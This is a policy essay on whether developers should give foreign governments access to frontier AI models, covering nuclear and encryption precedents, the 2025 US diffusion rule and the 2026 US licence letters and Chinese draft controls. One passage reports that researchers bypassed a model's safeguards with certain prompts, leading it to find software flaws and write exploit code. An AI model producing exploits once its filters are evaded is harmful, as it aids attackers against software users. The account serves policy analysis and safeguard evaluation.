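In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The case supports the argument that foreign testers might spy, though these inspectors were linked to the United States, which now accounts for most refusals of access. The most damaging nuclear theft was committed by an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s while working for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. He later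 led Pakistan's enrichment programme and sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Neither managed access nor a ban on foreign inspectors would have stopped him.

A chemical inspector may also need only a yes-or-no answer, but testing whether an AI model can write a working attack may give the tester the attack itself. Managed access is therefore a good precedent for tests that produce a score, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests in Swahili. It is a weaker precedent for cyber tests with the safeguards off, unless the developer or a trusted institute runs the test and releases only the result. Under the convention, a country that admits inspectors can also send them to other countries, whereas an AI developer that admits a foreign government gets no similar right in return.

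### Strong encryption at home, weak encryption abroad

The US controls on encryption in the 1990s are the main example of denial that the government itself largely abandoned. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. US law treated most encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because officials wanted American intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign communications.

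The limits applied to key length. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. For much of the 1990s, companies could readily export products with 40-bit keys, while Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted a single message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

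Foreign customers had alternatives to the weak version because the mathematics was public and companies elsewhere could write their own software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Encryption software was also easy to copy. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. In 1997 its supporters exported a later version legally by printing the source code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and scanning the pages in Norway.

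The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in stages, and in January 2000 it let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Exports to countries under US sanctions remained banned. One reason for the change was foreign competition, which American companies said was costing them sales. Online commerce also needed secure payments, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code could count as protected speech.

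The encryption controls probably did help American intelligence for several years, because many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their browser. How much they helped is secret. But the controls also did harm that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could make a browser use it. The flaw, known as FREAK, affected Americans too, and the NSA's website was among those vulnerable.

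### What kind of thing AI weights are

Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, so controls on them lack much of what makes nuclear controls work. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. Its inspectors measure the material in a plant and compare it with the records, so a theft can show up as a shortage. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so it creates no shortage to detect. To use the copy, a thief needs no scarce material, only computers powerful enough to run the model, which can be rented. The advanced chips used to train models are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but they matter for building a model, not for a country's request to test somebody else's.

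In other respects AI is closer to the nuclear case. Any good programmer in the 1990s could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but very few organisations can train a frontier model, and the methods are partly secret. A developer's refusal can therefore cause some delay, though far less than a nuclear supplier's. Kroenig dates the first sensitive nuclear help to Pakistan to 1974, and Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990. In cyber capabilities, closed AI models currently lead open-weight ones by about six months.

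The same AI model can also be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds a flaw in banking software can help a bank fix it or a thief exploit it, and withholding the model from a government prevents both uses. A country without nuclear weapons loses no civilian service, so being denied AI does a country more harm than being denied nuclear weapons. Encryption mostly protects its user, and the United States feared that its spread would leave intelligence agencies able to read less. The spread of AI is more dangerous because models can also be used to attack.

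A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off a customer, which a seller of encryption software couldn't do in 1995. Access to such a model resembles the supply of reactor fuel, which in Miller's account gives suppliers influence that they lose if they refuse to supply anything. A government that misuses its test sessions can be denied further ones, but that threat is less effective against a government that needs only one session to get what it wants.

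The strongest recent defence of the nuclear comparison is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that states should guard dangerous AI as they guard materials for weapons of mass destruction, by tracking advanced chips and protecting weights from theft. Their nonproliferation argument is about "rogue actors" such as terrorists. It gives a developer good reason to demand tight security from a foreign testing institute, but it doesn't imply that every government outside a small group is a rogue actor.

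Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and lacks the scarce, detectable materials that make nuclear controls enforceable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), add that nonproliferation can make societies more fragile, because it concentrates the technology in a few hands and leaves everyone else less prepared if the controls fail. Both objections are convincing about AI in general but weaker for a single unreleased model on a handful of servers, which is much easier to guard than a whole technology.

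Others accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, describes Atoms for Peace as a system in which Washington decided who could be trusted with knowledge. In the essay's account, Pakistan found under US sanctions that expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". The essay acknowledges that the sanctions responded to Pakistan's nuclear ambitions, and the conditions were meant to restrain such ambitions. But the complaint helps explain why the recipient may see revocable access, the arrangement that most reassures a developer, as another form of control.

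That resentment matters more when governments can turn to rival suppliers. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment warned that the United States was finding it harder to deny nuclear technology because competitors were eager to sell the same services with fewer conditions. It proposed "buying out" allies' sensitive programmes with political, economic and military aid in exchange for restraint. China is already competing for the same countries in AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, according to the *Express Tribune* essay. An American developer could offer something those courses do not, through a version of Carnegie's exchange. Governments would get regular supervised testing of an unreleased model if they agreed not to seek custody of the weights and to accept limits on how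 they use the results.

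## How the 2025 US diffusion rule treated model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It distinguished between holding a model and using it, putting export controls on the weights of frontier models for the first time but leaving remote queries unrestricted. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before anyone had to comply. The rule is still useful for judging a refusal to give a government access to a model, because the bureau had to specify which recipients it would not trust with the weights, and why.

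The document begins with a long preamble giving the bureau's reasons, then amends the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The preamble and the amendments conflict in places, and where they do, the amended regulations are the law.

### Three groups of countries

The rule divided countries into three groups, usually called tiers. It restricted both model weights and the advanced chips needed to train models, but its restrictions on the middle group were very different for weights than for chips.

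| Where the recipient has its headquarters | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 listed countries and territories | Generally no licence needed, if the buyer certified compliance | No licence needed, if the storage site met security guidelines |
| Most other countries, including Kenya, India and Brazil | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
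| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The national quota for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could get up to twice as much by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips, but this did not make it easier to get model weights. A Kenyan ministry that wanted weights faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one, even though Kenya had much better access to chips than China.

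Paragraph (a) of Supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the regulations lists the favoured destinations. They are the United States, six others outside Europe (Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) and 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland). None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia, so the list includes no country of the Global South as usually defined. It also omits Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore, although they are wealthy or friendly with the United States.

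The bureau named two criteria for the list. The first, which is the only one that concerns the security of model weights, was that the government had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology to countries or users that the United States considers dangerous. The second was that the country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests or, in the passage on weights, brought economic benefits.

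### Which weights the rule controlled

The regulations controlled model weights under classification number 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bureau used this total as a stand-in for a model's ability, since more computation generally produces a better model, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control models below this threshold because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

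A technical note explains how to count. For a simple network with *N* parameters (another name for weights) and *D* items of training data, the total is

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model of this kind with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the rule's threshold of 10²⁶.

When more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the count also included the operations used to train that closed model. This made it hard to avoid the rule through distillation. Suppose a developer trained a small model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that had itself taken 10²⁶. The small model's total would be at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, so its weights would be controlled.

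If 4E091 covered a model, anyone sending its weights abroad needed a licence, whatever the destination, unless an exception applied. Under the preamble, "every" application faces a presumption of denial, but section 742.6(b)(14) of the regulation applies that presumption only to recipients whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the listed destinations. Another part of the preamble is consistent with the regulation's narrower rule because it provides a presumption of approval for the listed destinations.

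If a developer outside the United States trained a model on chips or servers subject to US export rules, the weights also became subject to those rules, and stayed subject to them after any further training on other hardware. The bureau reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

The licence requirement also covered transfers within a country. As written, the rule would have required an Indian company that trained such a model in Bengaluru on Nvidia chips to get an American licence before giving the weights to its own government, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. But the company could have published the weights without a licence, because the rule exempted published weights.

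The rule was less strict for employees. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The rule waived its licence requirement for permanent employees of firms headquartered in the listed places, so a Kenyan engineer at an American developer could work with weights that a Kenyan ministry couldn't have. The exemption didn't cover a visiting official from that ministry.

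### A threshold that followed open-weight models

The bureau reasoned that an attacker would have "no incentive" to divert a closed model if anyone could download a better one. A second note to 4E091 therefore raised the threshold as open-weight models improved. The National Law Review described this as a scale that could "float upwards".

The threshold was the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. More efficient methods discovered later could not lower the threshold. If matching the best open-weight model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would not be controlled, but one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to decide.

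The note measured the wrong thing, however. The preamble says the exemption was for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The regulation compares operations instead, and the two comparisons can give different answers:

- An open-weight developer finds a cheap way to build an excellent model, and publishes both the model and the method, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold stays at 10²⁶. A closed model that is no better but took 1.2 × 10²⁶ remains controlled, though anyone can download its equal.
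- The threshold has risen to 2 × 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and secret techniques is far better than anything published. It escapes control.

Neither error is rare in principle, since developers compete to get more ability from less computation.

The regulation also let developers train open-weight models further without the new weights becoming controlled, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or 25% of the operations used to train the best open-weight model if that was higher. The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, which appears to be a mistake, because 25% of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵.

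The bureau exempted open models partly because they let governments and independent researchers assess risks and develop defences. A government seeks much the same benefit when it asks to test a closed model before release.

### Holding weights abroad without a licence

American developers often need to run their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there. The rule allowed this through a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (section 740.27). A company headquartered in a listed place could hold controlled weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, provided the storage site met three security guidelines. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, gives the guidelines in full.

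- **Baseline security (paragraph 14).** The site had to meet FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, with an accredited outside assessor confirming it every year. It also needed defences against tampering, a plan to prevent the seizure of chips, no windows in the core server areas, and either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
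- **Security for AI models (paragraph 15).** The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, log how people used the model, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights.
- **Staff (paragraph 18).** The operator had to vet everyone with access and run a programme against insider threats. Nobody who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an embargoed country could have unescorted access, which would exclude a guard in Nairobi who once served in Zimbabwe's army.

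Under paragraph 15, if someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to narrow that connection to a well-defined interface, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a model whose weights fill two terabytes, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second (2 × 10¹² ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷). Ordinary text answers to one user require far less than that, while a file-transfer link easily exceeds it.

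These guidelines resemble the measures that RAND recommends for defending against crime syndicates and industrial spies, and they apply to a site rather than a nationality. A well-funded agency in Ghana could meet them itself or hire a data centre that did. But meeting them helped only if the holder's headquarters were in a listed place.

### Three requests from Nairobi

Suppose an American developer has a closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, far more than any published model used, and someone in Kenya wants to use it. A data centre in Nairobi meets all three guidelines.

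A Norwegian company with no foreign parent wants to store the weights in a building in Kenya. Sending them there would normally require a licence under section 742.6(a)(13), but the company doesn't need one under the exception in section 740.27(a)(3), because its headquarters are in a listed country, Kenya is not under a US arms embargo, and the building qualifies.

The Kenyan government then asks for its own copy, to keep on its own dedicated machines in the same building, with the same guards, locks and alarms. It fails the first test because its headquarters are in Nairobi. It needs a licence whether the file comes from the developer in California or from the Norwegian company there, and section 742.6(b)(14) sets a presumption of denial. The bureau could still grant a licence, and under the preamble it would review each application for the risk of diversion and the security of the holder.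 No one knows how often it would have approved one.

In the third case, the Kenyan government asks only to query the model on the developer's computers in the United States. The weights stay there, so 4E091 doesn't apply. The preamble says that the rule "imposes no new restrictions" on access through applications and programming interfaces, and paragraph 7 of the guidelines confirms that approved data centres could offer such access too. This is consistent with an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau said that a company wasn't exporting anything merely by supplying computing power over the internet.

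Other export rules could still apply to the model's output. Classification 4E001.c covers technology for developing "intrusion software", so a working attack that the model wrote with its safeguards off might need its own licence. Testing whether the model refuses requests in Swahili would not raise this problem. The notes to 4E001.c also exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, which would protect much honest testing.

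The Norwegian company could also keep the weights in Nairobi and let the ministry query them there. The rule would have allowed this without a licence, as long as the company had actual control of the machines. Kenya would get answers with little delay and without relying on an undersea cable, but it would still depend on the company.

The diffusion rule would not have stopped the Kenyan government from testing an unreleased model through supervised queries. A developer could have cited the rule to refuse the government custody of the model's weights, but not to refuse such a test.

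### The official reasons

The bureau relied on the US intelligence community's 2024 annual threat assessment and a Department of Homeland Security report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It expected advanced models to help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist mass surveillance and other human rights abuses. It also worried about foreign armies using them to plan faster and run autonomous weapons.

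Terrorism and surveillance call for different precautions. A terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep using them for weapons advice, and nobody could cut off its access. The bureau used this example to justify the presumption of denial. It made the leakage argument, that a single diversion could do extreme harm and would lead to others because weights are so easy to copy. With surveillance, the suspected abuser would often be the recipient government itself. The rule dealt with that partly by requiring approved data centres to prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses, wherever their customers were.

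The bureau acknowledged in the preamble that exporting weights increases the risk of theft even when the recipient is trustworthy and the destination is an ally with strong export controls. It still accepted that risk for 18 places and set conditions to manage it. It favored a staged release, which would give time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. It also wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, which is more an economic and military aim than a safeguard against leaks.

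### Judging a recipient by its headquarters

The best argument for basing controls on a company's headquarters is that controls based on location had already failed. The bureau pointed to credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries with no controls. If the rule had depended only on where the servers were, a Chinese company could have opened an office in Nairobi, rented a secure building and received the weights. Basing the restriction on who ultimately controls the holder prevents this.

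The location of an organisation's headquarters also gives some indication of how it will treat the weights after a security inspection. An inspector can check that a building has guards and sealed machines, but whoever runs the organisation can later dismiss the guards. A Norwegian company that passed the weights on would have to answer to Norwegian regulators, who cooperate with Washington, and could lose its access to American technology. An exporter can also usually find out where a company is based in an afternoon, while a proper security assessment of a foreign ministry takes months and depends on secrets the exporter doesn't have. When a single mistake can't be undone, a crude rule that people can apply reliably may work better than a subtler one.

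I expect a cautious official to find this persuasive for companies. It works less well for governments. A state is harder to hold to account than a firm, but the exception didn't distinguish between the two.

The licence exception for model weights covered any "entity" based in a listed place, which on its face included the Norwegian government. The same rule had another licence exception, for chip manufacturing, that was open only to private companies and expressly excluded governments. The drafters could have excluded governments from the weights exception too, but did not. A Norwegian ministry could therefore hold weights that a Kenyan ministry could not, and the difficulty of suing a sovereign state does not explain the difference.

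The treatment of approved data centres is even harder to defend, because the United States could inspect a company, approve it and trust it with thousands of advanced chips, yet still presume it unfit to store controlled weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies based almost anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries could apply for "validated" status, which let them buy large numbers of these chips. A Kenyan applicant had to follow the same three guidelines as the Norwegian one and pass checks on its owners, its suppliers and any links to foreign armies. Even after approval, it couldn't store controlled weights in its own data centre, because paragraph 8 of the guidelines allowed storage outside the listed places only where a company from a listed place owned or operated the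 site.

Stolen chips are easier to trace than a copied file, and the harm from losing weights is greater. These facts justify stricter security for weights than for chips, for everyone, but they don't show that the approved Kenyan company is more likely to lose the file than a Norwegian one working to the same standard. The preamble contains no findings about individual countries that might show this, and it doesn't explain why Spain qualified and Portugal didn't. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission complained that the chip restrictions applied to some EU members and not others.

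The presumption of denial was also stricter than the stated aim required. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed a "consistent level of scrutiny" for every application, and case-by-case review would have provided that without deciding most of them in advance. In January 2026, the bureau adopted case-by-case review for certain advanced chips going to China and Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Chips differ from weights, but if officials can assess Chinese chip buyers individually, they can presumably do the same for a Kenyan agency seeking weights.

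Asking where a company is headquartered is a sensible first step in deciding who may hold model weights, mainly because it exposes hidden owners. But it fails as the deciding test because it leaves an applicant with nothing to correct.

### Abandoned but apparently not repealed

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet the three security guidelines. Even on the original timetable, a company could have used the exception to hold weights abroad for eight months before it had to meet the guidelines.

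On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department did not claim that weights were safe to export or that the bureau had misjudged the dangers. It promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement.

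Neither a formal repeal nor a replacement rule seems to have appeared by late 2026. In July 2026, the Federal Register's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule still pointed to an item on the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which records a plan to repeal it. AGORA lists the rule as "now defunct", which is accurate in practice, but announcing that a regulation won't be enforced does not repeal it. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise a developer to ask the bureau before sending controlled weights abroad. The next US restriction on frontier models, a June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos that Tech Brew called "abrupt", did not use the rule's country list and also cut off foreign users' access.

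## Government control of access in 2026: the US letters and the Chinese draft

The diffusion rule controlled copies of a model's weights but not remote use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models at all. This requirement affects any foreign government seeking a pre-release test, even one that asks only for supervised queries. China published draft controls in October that would restrict transfers of AI technology but not queries.

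### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), meant to give the US government early access to the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days, and the signed order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

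Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That statement applies only to the section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used other laws to impose a licence requirement.

### The letters of 12 and 26 June

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

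| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Second letter exempts "certain trusted partners" | None | A set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | The public, worldwide, from 1 July | The same US organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

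Anthropic announced that the licence requirement had ended for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited after 30 June. The model had never been open to the public, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government before giving it to more partners at home and abroad. This explains why other accounts seem to conflict with the announcement. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's post on 30 June, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentioned approving only Fable 5, and in July the National Law Review described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved US institutions. From July, a foreign organisation without Mythos 5 had no licence to apply for and was waiting on an informal arrangement between Anthropic and the White House.

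The shutdown applied to Americans and foreigners alike, but the exemption of 26 June distinguished between them. It covered only Mythos 5, and freed the trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That left out ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, although it also works to defend critical infrastructure. The first letter had also covered AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

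At the G7 summit in June, France's President Macron raised the problem at a lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. A trusted-partner arrangement within the G7 could address that concern for France or Japan, but it would not help the Global South, which has no member in the group.

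### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

The government has not published either letter, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic and from lawyers who have described the letters. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* attributes the order to fear that a China-linked group might gain access to the models and recreate their abilities, but the article is a second-hand summary of claims it calls unconfirmed.

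In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. By 30 June Anthropic had tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

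If those tests are right, the order did not deny attackers anything useful, at least for this technique, because anyone could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

The abilities behind Fable 5's filters are a better argument for the government's first reaction than the specific flaws. Without the filters, Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Someone who gets past the filters once may find a way to get past them more widely. Officials couldn't know on 12 June how widely Amazon's technique would work, and a pause of a few days to find out would have been reasonable.

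But that is a reason to pause the model for everyone, since an American criminal could type the same prompts as a Russian one. The letter didn't bar the American, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart and shut out both.

Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new filter, which also had nothing to do with nationality. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic then reopened Fable 5 to the world. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The third of the four conditions for a refusal concerns whether a condition on access can reduce the risk enough, and here one reduced it enough to satisfy the US government within three weeks.

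Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models really can do the same. Publishing the scale would help a foreign government, which could then ask what score had led to its exclusion.

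### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't cover. The department had used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chips to China. According to the National Law Review, the only public evidence of that letter was Nvidia's filing to its investors.

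Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two powers that the Anthropic letter relied on:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department place interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries of concern, which include China and Russia.

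Both powers apply to exports of an item. The department therefore had to treat the model as an item and a foreigner's use of it as an export, and Mayer Brown considers both steps new. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter doesn't identify that other thing. The letter also departed from the 2009 advisory opinion on remote computing and two later opinions, from 2011 and 2014, under which remote use is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the department's website at the time. According to Tech Policy Press, the department used powers designed for transfers of an identifiable thing between two parties to control a service that anyone can call at any time.

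The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress in the summer of 2026, would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have this power. That inference is fair but weak, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about whether a power already exists.

The government's best legal argument is probably the risk of military-intelligence use, because Mythos 5's abilities are real and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports the concern. It is harder to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner on that basis. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence doesn't obviously cover a hospital in Accra, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it that way. The firm suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds,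 using an existing holding category for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models it covered.

A customer took the dispute to court. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It has employees in Canada, who would have needed a licence. The complaint argues that the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). No ruling seems to have become public by late 2026. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the judge may find that there is nothing left to strike down, and in that case the department could send another such letter without any court having decided whether the first was lawful. (Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's attempt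 to label it a supply-chain risk, which Fortune (2026) covers, are a separate matter.)

Anthropic did not go to court over the letter. In its June statement, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August, two months after the order. An official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

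By then, developers were letting the government vet their customers. On 26 June, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group at the government's request, and that it had shared the group's names with officials. The National Law Review says that OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers.

The White House told reporters in August that it didn't plan to publish the framework. Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on new cyber abilities, for both attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep this private. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and right had asked for publication, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of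 the preview that large companies received. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Companies that want to become trusted partners also lack clear information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and describes widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration. No membership criteria for companies or foreign governments seem to have become public by late 2026.

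Semafor's argument justifies keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published test and an adversary might learn from the questions which attacks worry the NSA. The argument doesn't extend to the entry requirements. An applicant that knows it needs hardware login keys and vetted staff can get them, and an adversary learns little from the list. The diffusion rule published its security guidelines in detail, including the guards' response time.

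Legally, the developer still decides who may query an unreleased model, unless the government sends another letter. In practice it shares that decision with the White House. Developers saw from the June letter what could happen if they displeased the government, and the request in September to keep new models from British testers showed that officials were willing to use their influence against a close ally. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government more early access for "designated government partners", along with its own staff to help them and computing power for their tests.

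### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The commerce ministry gave a security reason much like the American one. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the ministry's aim of ensuring "the safety and controllability" of AI and reports its concern that non-state groups might use the technology to attack infrastructure, defence industries or government systems.

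The entry on large models would require a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, a model is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
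| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| "Global leading" ability, meaning a place in the world's top ten | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The first threshold is the same as the diffusion rule's, but in China the second matters more. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The usual estimate of training operations counts only the parameters in use. One of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time, if its name follows the usual convention. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the total would be 6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a sixth of the first threshold. The model easily exceeds the second.

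The third threshold could cover almost any popular model. A model qualifies by ranking in the top ten for performance, safety, training efficiency or number of uses, so a weak but cheap model could qualify on usage alone. Ranking bodies also often disagree about which models belong in the top ten.

Some news reports, including one in The Straits Times, imply that the thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats such training data as a separate ground for control. A model trained without important data may therefore still need a licence because of its size.

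The Chinese draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not querying them through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which explained that this exclusion applies even to a service that runs on a controlled model. The draft also excludes technology that is already public, such as weights anyone can download. A Chinese company that runs a covered model on its own servers abroad could get a licence automatically.

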